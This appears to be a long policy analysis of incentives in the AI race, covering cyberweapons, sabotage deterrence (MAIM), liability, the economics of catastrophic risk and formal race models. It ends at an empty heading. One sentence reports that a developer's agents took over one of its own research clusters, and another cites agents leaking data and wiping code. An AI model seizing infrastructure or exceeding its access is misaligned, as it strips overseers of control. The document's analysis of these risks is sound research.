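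Better secrecy could have kept others from using EternalBlue, but secrecy also delayed the repair of the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The NSA reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft, and during that time American computers were as vulnerable to it as foreign ones. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, but many users had not installed it when WannaCry began to spread.

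A state that finds a software flaw can keep it secret for an attack or have it repaired. Rivals run much of the same software, so a repair protects the state's enemies as well as its own citizens. AI should make keeping flaws secret less attractive. If models can find flaws easily, a rival is more likely to find the same one soon, and the secret may lose its value before anyone uses it. A state with many computers to protect would then have a stronger selfish reason to report the flaws it finds.

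Software repairs are slow in the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that software for power grids and water systems can go unrepaired for years or even decades, because the systems can't stop running or the companies that made the software no longer exist. The countries that build the best AI also depend heavily on such systems, so they might lose more in an exchange of cyberattacks than a poorer enemy would.

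The AI model that performs the attack can also spread. According to AISI, recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber capability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in a joint British and American test, so the gap has not closed. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra in 2027. A lead of less than a year is less useful to an attacker than a longer one, and when it ends the leader has to defend its own networks against the same capability.

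The leading countries are already exposed to such attacks. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted hackers recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British target as the Department for Work and Pensions, which had some online services down for days.

As with misuse, a developer gains little by waiting if its rivals can make the same progress without copying its models. Repairing networks then achieves more than waiting. The developer can also limit access to the most dangerous features. According to UNIAN's Ukrainian news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and requires separate checks for access to cyber functions. Those checks don't affect a government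 that gets its own version.

### Retaliation and preventive attack

An enemy can also harm a weapon's builder by striking back. To retaliate for a cyberattack, the enemy must know who carried it out, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may make attacks harder to trace. A preventive attack on an AI project doesn't require tracing an earlier attack, because the target is a visible data centre.

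Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use this threat for deterrence. If one state seemed about to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do so whether or not they expected the leading state to keep control of its system. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

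A rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no country could protect itself. A data centre above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, while one deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and could be sabotaged during construction.

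In the earlier model's terms, the threat of sabotage turns external harm into own harm. A state that races endangers its rival, and the rival's threat exposes the racing state to harm that it can avoid by holding back. Suppose that accelerating is worth 16 if nobody interferes, and that sabotage would wipe out this gain and destroy another 24 in equipment and research. The threat then deters a state that thinks sabotage is more than 40% likely. If sabotage destroyed only 4 beyond the lost gain, the threat would deter only a state that thinks sabotage is more than 80% likely.

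In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that governments would believe the threat. Each would have to be confident that its rival took superintelligence seriously, would notice an attempt to build it and would accept the risk of war to stop it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. The approach of superintelligence would be harder to recognise than a nuclear programme, and officials would be tempted to pretend that nothing was happening.

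Sabotage might also achieve too little. thezvi suspects that it would gain a few months at most, and that it will get harder as AI systems check for errors and companies take security more seriously. The Zero Energy results are some evidence to the contrary, since they suggest AI will make break-ins cheaper. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters in July 2026, so a leading developer's security can fail badly. But a project that expected attack would have human defenders and might disconnect its most valuable computers from the internet.

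The more effective forms of sabotage carry a greater risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it hard to imagine that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But it adds that American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis.

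Countries may also carry out sabotage rather than only threaten it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in the basic game each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do it. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and uncontrolled AI. The argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on a threat that neither side has to carry out, but in Root's basic game both sides carry it out.

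The threat of sabotage gives a state reason to abandon its visible bid for dominance, but also reason to hide it. Secrecy can make everyone less safe, because a state that suspects a hidden project might attack a rival that has none, as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had. The harm is then no longer own harm, because holding back no longer protects a state. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore support inspections that would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want data centres far from cities and a shared understanding of which acts of sabotage count as escalation. If an exchange of sabotage became a war between nuclear powers, the harm would be shared.

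Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They reject the idea that the country must either win the race or slow it down. If these measures let a country survive second place, it would lose less by coming second, and in the earlier model it would gain less from accelerating. Frelinger and Mueller's plan conflicts with MAIM on whether AI projects should be protected from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues need large projects to remain vulnerable, because an AI industry that could survive sabotage would have less reason to fear it. They suggest formal understandings against fortifying these projects, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.

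### How far the comparison with conventional weapons holds

The comparison with conventional weapons works well for a specialised military system, such as software that aims artillery or guides a drone. Most of the harm falls on the enemy, and the user's own losses lead to better engineering. A state that gave up such a system unilaterally would gain little safety and might lose a war.

The comparison with guns and shells is weaker for a general model that can break into networks. If a state keeps a software flaw secret so that its hackers can use it, its own computers stay vulnerable too. Unlike a captured gun, a stolen model can run on as many computers as the thief can afford. A general model may also pursue targets that nobody gave it. In these respects it is more like a contagious disease, or chlorine gas that can blow back on the army that releases it.

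States have sometimes given up weapons of that sort for their own reasons. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. It already had a nuclear deterrent, and officials doubted that biological weapons would add much. Scientists also warned that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly expanded its programme, which led to the deaths at Sverdlovsk.

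Like germ weapons, AI cyberweapons spread easily, but few governments believe they add little to a state's existing arsenal. A government that expects them to be decisive will probably accept some blowback and work on better targeting and stronger defences at home. It would have more reason to hold back if its own networks stayed so vulnerable that it expected to lose more from the weapon's spread than it gained from having it first.

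## The company, its leaders and its state as different bearers of risk

A frontier AI company, the people who run it and the state where it is based can lose very different amounts in the same disaster, so the risk of it may give one of them a reason to hold back and leave another almost indifferent. For example, a government weighing the risk of a cyberattack has to consider every hospital and power station in its country, but the company that built the AI model owns hardly any of them.

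| Harm caused by the company's system | What the company can lose | What its chief executive can lose | What its state can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins at foreign businesses** | Damages and some customers | Reputation | Some goodwill abroad |
| **A long blackout at home** | Damages, up to everything it owns | Job, reputation and shares | Nearly all of the damage |
| **Human extinction** | Everything it owns | Their own life | All of its citizens |

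Most of the harm from the blackout falls on people outside the company. For the chief executive it is a personal setback, and for the state it is a national disaster. A leader may even gain from something that harms the country, such as an AI-enabled coup. What counts as the developer's self-interest therefore depends on who makes the decision.

### A company can lose only what it owns

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the money they invested but don't have to pay the company's debts. If a court awards victims more than the company owns, the company goes bankrupt and the victims never receive the rest.

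Suppose a company worth $900 billion causes $9 trillion of damage. It can pay at most a tenth of that, so other people bear at least $8.1 trillion. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the expected damage is $90 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $9 billion. A project that carries this risk and would earn the company $20 billion is worth doing for its shareholders, although on average it leaves society as a whole $70 billion worse off.

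The limit also affects which precautions shareholders have a reason to pay for. A safeguard that cut the damage from $9 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public $7 trillion and the shareholders nothing, because they would lose their $900 billion either way. They gain if the disaster becomes less likely, but a smaller disaster helps them only if the company would survive it.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, but their possible gains have no such limit. If they cared only about their expected wealth, shareholders in a $900 billion company would accept a 90% chance of ruin in return for a 10% chance of adding $9 trillion to its value, since the expected gain is $900 billion and the expected loss $810 billion. However, many of them also own shares in other companies, which would be harmed by a disaster that caused $9 trillion in damage. A pension fund invested in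 the whole economy therefore has more reason to want caution than a founder with nearly everything in one company.

### Making the company pay

Liability makes external harm costly to the company too, because it has to compensate the people its systems injure. In the earlier model, this raises *o*, the developer's own cost, which can restrain it even when its rival is racing.

American law only partly makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, identifies two gaps. Victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts can award only limited punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation. Weil wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?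 You Buy It.*, he points out that the law already applies strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers.

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of the $9 trillion disaster, because the company still can't pay for it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging companies punitive damages before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for, the court would add a sum to the damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

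Suppose the $900 billion company runs its AI agents in a way that carries a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of the $9 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $9 billion, of which the company would bear only $0.9 billion. To make up the missing $8.1 billion, a court would have to add $81 billion to the damages whenever the smaller accident happened. The company could pay this, and the prospect of doing so would make it weigh the whole expected cost in advance. But the added damages would be 810 times the compensation, so awarding them would require a large change in the law.

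A company could also avoid the $81 billion by preventing only the smaller accidents. It might keep its agents away from customers while doing nothing about the flaw that could cause the catastrophe. In a comment on his own post, Weil concedes that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning shots without reducing the larger risk by much. He would therefore base damages on how far preventing that kind of accident also prevents the catastrophe. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because judges would have to estimate both the chance of something that has never happened and how much various precautions would lower it.

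Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability deals directly with the central problem. His argument is strong for accidents that leave an identifiable victim and a solvent company. For larger disasters, regulation has the advantage that a regulator can require precautions before an accident happens, although the regulator must also judge the risk.

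Insurance would also make companies pay in advance. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of his talk (Harvard College, 2026). Insurers would charge careless companies more and would want to inspect their work. But insurers also have limited funds, and none could pay for $9 trillion of damage.

An AI company can lose customers over accidents even if nobody sues it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, citing agents that leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. If these accidents cause large losses, the businesses and countries that gain most from AI may be those that manage accidents best, even if they adopted it later. AI companies would then have a commercial reason to sell reliable systems.

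That pressure works best when the customer is also the victim. A customer will look for another supplier if its own code disappears, but may not care if its supplier broke into a stranger's computers. Customers also have to be able to recognise a risky product. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

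None of these methods can make a company pay for a disaster that leaves no courts, insurers or customers. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that liability could still deter such a disaster. For this to work, a company would have to take seriously the possibility of a smaller disaster that it survived. Liability also restrains only companies that a court can reach, so a foreign rival may escape it.

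### What a catastrophe costs a government

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so about 96% of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe would be external harm from its point of view. But even a government that cares only about its own citizens would lose all of them if humanity died out.

Governments already have a way to put such losses in money. They estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, for example by comparing wages in safe and dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, as Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

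A 1% risk of killing all 340 million Americans amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. At $11.8 million per death, the expected loss is about $40 trillion. The range of values per death gives $24 trillion to $56 trillion, and a value of $13 million, which allows for some growth in prices and incomes since 2021, gives about $44 trillion. The company is worth $900 billion, so it could never lose more than a small fraction of these amounts, even if the risk were 100%.

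The calculation stretches a method designed for small risks. The average American would have to pay $118,000 to remove the 1% risk, and few people have that much to spare. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, values a life at $10 million and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. He suggests spreading the cost over time. If the danger would arrive over the next two decades, spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) compares this with the Covid pandemic, when he estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of output to reduce a risk of death.

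Shulman and Thornley calculate whether particular programmes would be worth their cost. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these come to about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. On that basis, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

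They then propose a set of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. Even with the lowest official value per life, a high discount rate of 7% a year and no benefit until the end of the decade, they estimate a benefit of $646 billion, about $517 billion of which would go to Americans already alive. With the main official value, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

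Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on concern for foreigners or for people not yet born, so it fits a selfish state well. Its weakest part is the size of the assumed reduction in risk. They call 0.1 percentage points a low bar, but they don't measure the effect of any programme. Their AI proposals are for research on safety and governance, at up to $10 billion, while almost $300 billion of the costs they itemise would go to preventing epidemics. The argument justifies much more prevention, but it doesn't show that a state should slow AI down. They warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures and other useful technology.

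The same method can be used to value a pause. If stopping for a year lowered the risk of national extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit to Americans would be worth about $4 trillion. A selfish government should then stop if the pause cost less than that, including the cost of falling behind. But the estimated reduction must account for how rivals respond, and it might disappear if they carried on and created the same danger. An agreement between countries can also make more expensive precautions worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion programme that would lower the risk by 0.1 points over a decade. By their cautious estimates, it would be too expensive for the United States to fund alone, but a group of countries could share the cost.

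A state with a strong interest in caution can have a government that ignores that interest, because no official personally loses the $40 trillion. A minister who permits a 1% risk of catastrophe might leave office before one happens, and voters may reward the visible growth in the meantime.

### Growth against survival

A government also has to count what AI could do for its citizens. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how much risk of extinction a planner who counts everyone equally should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction.

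Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American and a year's consumption $40,000, a ratio of about 6. Since the growth rate is ten times the risk, using AI is worthwhile until the ratio reaches 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they value extra goods less and staying alive more.

The result depends on how quickly that happens. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people have to become 55 times richer before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the ratio can reach 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner then stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should never start in either case. Jones says he made these risk figures up, so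 one in three is not an estimate of how much risk society should accept from real AI.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10%, both when the yearly death rate halves and when it stays the same. Jones uses γ (gamma) to measure how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption | Growth only | Growth and half as many deaths |
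|---|---|---|
| **Falls slowly (γ = 1.01)** | 35% | 57% |
| **Falls faster (γ = 2)** | 4.9% | 29% |
| **Falls very fast (γ = 3)** | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medical progress makes such a difference because, in this model, extra years of life keep their value, while extra goods are worth less and less. The planner cares only about a person's total risk of death, whether from cancer or AI. But this treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse and so accept less risk.

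He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds growth from sources other than AI, as well as pauses, to the model. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, partly because an economy that will keep growing anyway has less to gain from taking it.

The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, since they already have most of the goods they want. By that reasoning, the founders of AI companies should be among the least willing to risk extinction for growth. One explanation for why they might not be, suggested in Jones's slides, is that entrepreneurs are perhaps not very averse to risk. Longer life could matter more to them, because even a billionaire can't buy it today.

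### Longer life as a reason to hurry

The leaders of an AI company or a government would die in an extinction like everyone else. This personal reason for caution is weaker than it seems, because they will die eventually anyway and superintelligence might prevent that.

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what this possibility means for people alive today. Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about extinction from AI, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an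 expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but Bostrom thinks the more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting lets safety work reduce the risk, but some people die in the meantime. The table applies his basic formula to people with different amounts of life left, assuming that a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. It gives the level of risk at which further waiting would shorten a person's expected life.

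| Years of life left without superintelligence | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|
| **60** | 13% |
| **40** | 19% |
| **20** | 32% |
| **10** | 48% |

An old person should accept far more risk than a young one, who is less likely to die waiting for the launch. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people should also want an earlier date, since they have less to lose. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the 40-year figure falls from 19% to about 15%.

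*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also concludes that a selfish actor would stop waiting and deploy AGI sooner than is best for humanity as a whole. Humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the AI risk by more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes, which is small. A selfish person weighs the same safety gain against their own chance of dying that year, which is much larger.

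Bostrom's calculation still supports pausing in some cases. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a company has built a dangerous system but before it releases it, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of the cases he considers, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. A company could pause on its own by using up its lead over competitors, but he estimates the current leader is only a few months ahead.

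Bostrom does not present the paper as policy advice, and he leaves out future generations. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to that omission in *Full speed ahead!* He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom grants that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. When he allows for such caution in a later model, the recommended waits are longer, but substantial risks are still acceptable.

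Häggström's strongest objection is that a company launching superintelligence chooses for everybody without their consent, unlike a patient deciding whether to have a risky operation. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. A leader's willingness to gamble therefore can't justify imposing the gamble on others, though a selfish leader could still be right about their own interests.

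If ordinary research or weaker AI greatly slowed ageing, people could wait much longer for a safe superintelligence without dying first. Anyone who expects such an advance soon has less reason to rush superintelligence, even if they care only about living as long as possible.

The hope of living longer gives a company's leader less reason to race than to oppose a long pause. A chief executive who wants a cure for ageing would benefit from it whoever built the system, unless the winner withheld it from them. In the earlier model, the cure adds about as much to the loser's payoff *B* as to the winner's payoff *A*, so it hardly changes the gain from coming first. But if every company agreed to stop for 30 years, an old executive would probably die before the cure arrived, so they might resist the agreement even if they were willing to lose the race.

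The gains that depend on winning are money, fame and power. Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might receive disproportionate profits and glory, but he leaves this out of his calculations. Including these rewards would raise the risk leaders are willing to take. Their staff face the same danger of death and may own shares, but most would gain much less fame and power, so they have less reason to gamble, and they also have less say over the pace of development.

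Leaders who differ in age, ambition and beliefs will disagree about when the risk is low enough. Häggström warns that intelligent people can still reason their way to a conclusion they already want. Shulman and Thornley add that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, so the person who has misjudged it worst may make the decision to launch.

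## Whether a catastrophe shared by all stops a race

Several recent models of the AI race assume that one uncontrolled system would ruin everybody, including its developer. But a large enough catastrophe stops the race in only some of these models, while in others its size makes no difference. Much depends on what each model assumes the rival will do when one side holds back.

### When both sides can wait

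The simplest argument for restraint is in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If one builds alone and keeps control of its system, it gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control with probability *p*, and then both sides lose *D*. Side A can therefore expect:

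| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| **A builds** | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

Against a restrained rival, building stops paying once the expected loss *pD* is larger than the expected gain (1 − *p*)*W*. That happens when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Mutual restraint is stable above this threshold. The threshold is 10%, as mentioned earlier, when doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% when doom is 99 times as bad.

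If its rival builds, A has an expected loss of *pD* from doom whatever it does. Refraining adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*, so building is better however large *D* is. Suppose winning is worth 10, doom is worth −90 and the chance of doom is 20%. A side that builds alone can expect −10, so two sides that trust each other will both refrain. If both build, each can expect −18, while a side that refrains when the other builds can expect −26. A side that expects its rival to build will therefore build too, despite the risk of doom.

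For the race to stop, each side's estimate of the risk also has to be above its own threshold. If America puts the chance of doom at 15% and China puts it at 5%, and each has a threshold of 10%, China will build even if America refrains, and America, knowing this, will build too.

The post cites statements by company leaders as evidence that they take the danger seriously enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it isn't zero. The calculation also depends on how much worse each man thinks doom would be than winning, which these statements don't cover. One commenter says that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad for somebody who wants their own values to shape the whole future. The threshold would then be 50% or higher, although the commenter doubts that real leaders reason this way.

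### Why the catastrophe cancels

Tan starts with a race that is already under way and concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on it. One player, the leader, deploys AGI first at a cost *I*. With probability π the system is aligned, meaning that it does what its developer intends. The leader then gains the system's whole value *V* and the follower gets nothing. If the system is not aligned, both players lose *D*. They can expect:

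Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player leads or follows. A player choosing between the two can therefore ignore it, and will prefer to lead whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, deployment costs 8, the system is worth 30 and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect 24 − 20 − 8, or −4, and the follower can expect −20. Each player therefore hurries to lead, even though the leader can expect a loss. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader can expect −184 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 16.

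In this example, players prefer leading to following once the system is worth more than 10. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 35, when deployment becomes profitable after counting the risk of catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. When the catastrophe grows from 100 to 1,000, the upper end of the region rises from 35 to 260 and the lower end stays at 10. Players in the race still deploy as early as before, but a player with no rival would refuse many more of those deployments.

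He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike stays at peace and gets a payoff of 0, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But the comparison assumes a peaceful rival in the nuclear case and a rival that deploys in the AI case. Refraining from a first strike or from deploying AGI protects a player only if the rival also refrains.

The missing case is the one where neither player deploys. If both then get 0, and simultaneous deployment gives each an even chance of leading, the example becomes:

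| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Player waits** | 0 | −20 |
| **Player deploys** | −4 | −12 |

This is a coordination game, as is every other case in the suicide region, because leading there is worse than getting nothing but better than following. A larger catastrophe widens the region in which fear drives both players to deploy. In that same region, two players who trusted each other would both wait. Tan and the LessWrong post describe nearly the same game but emphasise different stable outcomes.

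Waiting could even improve the result, since Tan assumes that the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. If a delay raised it from 80% to 95% and nothing else changed, the leader's expected payoff would rise from −4 to 15.5 and the follower's from −20 to −5. Tan still expects voluntary pauses to fail, because he treats the rival's acceleration as given once a race has begun. That assumption may well be realistic, but it doesn't follow from the cancellation of *D*.

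### Liability, a shared prize and warning shots

Tan wants to change the payoffs, first by charging the leader a penalty that the follower does not share. A company would have to set money aside before deployment, in a catastrophe bond or an account that an independent custodian controls. It would get the money back only if the deployment was safe.

His formulas require a penalty of 2*D*. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the value at which players deploy from 10 to 35, the point where a player with no rival would deploy. A penalty of 200 would raise it to 60, where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. The second 100 makes the leader take account of the rival's losses as well as its own. (People outside the race still don't count.)

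Tan acknowledges that nobody could set aside twice the cost of global ruin, but he thinks a smaller penalty would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. His proposal may also need less money than his formula implies. Under the formula, a company pays the penalty only if its system turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20% chance in the example. But Tan also writes that a company should forfeit its money if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A certain loss of 40 deters a risk-neutral company as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the certificate rule would need only a fifth of the money.

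The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, the players would agree in advance that the winner will give the loser part of the value of a successful system. In the example, giving the loser about 42% would have the same effect as the penalty of 200. A larger catastrophe requires a larger share, up to a limit of half. With an equal split, following is always better than leading because the follower gets the same share without paying for deployment, so each player would wait for the other even if the system were perfectly safe. Tan considers this extra delay a useful margin against error. But a promise to share is hard to enforce against a winner with the total dominance he assumes.

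He expects warning shots, disasters short of extinction, to do little unless they lead governments to adopt one of these remedies. A frightening accident may convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but *D* cancels out whatever its size.

An accident could also teach players that alignment is less likely. That does affect the race in his model, because they gain only from an aligned system. If the estimated chance of alignment fell from 80% to 40%, players would wait until the system was worth 20 instead of 10. Since it is worth 30 in the example, they would still deploy. To stop them, an accident would have to lower the estimate much further or happen while the system was still worth little.

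The risk of an accident can even speed up the race if each player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because following then means accepting the rival's higher risk. If a player puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, leading is worth an extra 10 to it when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and an extra 100 when the loss would be 1,000. Tan calls this extra value the saviour premium. A player that fears catastrophe more therefore has a stronger reason to hurry, as in Carlsmith's example of a country that trusts itself to be more careful.

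### Racing by degrees

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single decision to deploy with a continuing choice of speed. Each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, from zero up to a maximum, and can change speed at any time. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the level safety has reached. Once that firm goes further, a disaster may happen at any time, and the danger can grow as it gets further ahead of safety.

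A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Firms race if they develop at full speed, and pace themselves if they keep development in step with safety.

The results are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 30% a year if it develops at full speed, and shrink by 20% a year if its rival does. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, and the yearly risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leading firm passes it. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give three regions:

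| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level | What is stable |
|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Only racing |
| **5% to 15%** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 15%** | Only pacing |

If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each gains 15 percentage points of yearly growth from its own extra speed and loses 10 from its rival's extra speed. The net gain is 5 points, so a race is worth it to them only if the risk is below 5% a year.

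The upper limit concerns a firm that is ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader keeps to the safe level, it gives up 15 points of growth a year but avoids the risk until the rival catches up. When the risk is above 15%, slowing down for a while is worth more to the leader than keeping its whole lead, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

The danger doesn't cancel here, because the leader's speed determines the risk to both firms. The leader can stop adding to the danger without anyone else's agreement, and can resume later.

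Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at 80% of the maximum speed, the limits would fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%, since racing would bring less extra growth. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patience favours pacing when the risk rises with distance, because patient firms care more about the high risks late in a race.

The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about other people's losses, so in this respect the model gives a conservative estimate of restraint. It also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can't speed it up by moving researchers from capability to safety.

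### When a leader slows down alone

In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may go somewhat beyond the safe level, but then stops until either safety or the rival catches up. After that, both firms develop at the pace at which safety advances.

By slowing down, the leader gives up some or all of its lead, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rival will do next. In one of the paper's examples, the risk is in the middle region and the leader starts exactly at the safe level with a small lead. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader slows down at once and both firms stay safe permanently. If the rival will never slow down, the leader can get only a short period of safety. Relative to its current profits, it earns 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing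 immediately, so it races. The difference is about 1.5%, which suggests that a modest change in expectations could alter the choice.

A leader also needs to slow down early, because the systems it has already built remain dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. If the leader is far beyond the safe level, it faces a long wait with no growth and continuing risk, so it may race forever even if the rival would have cooperated. Two tied firms behave the same way once they are too far beyond the safe level.

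A company in second place cannot stop the danger by slowing down, because the leader would still be beyond the safe level. It therefore has a much weaker selfish reason to pause than the leader does.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

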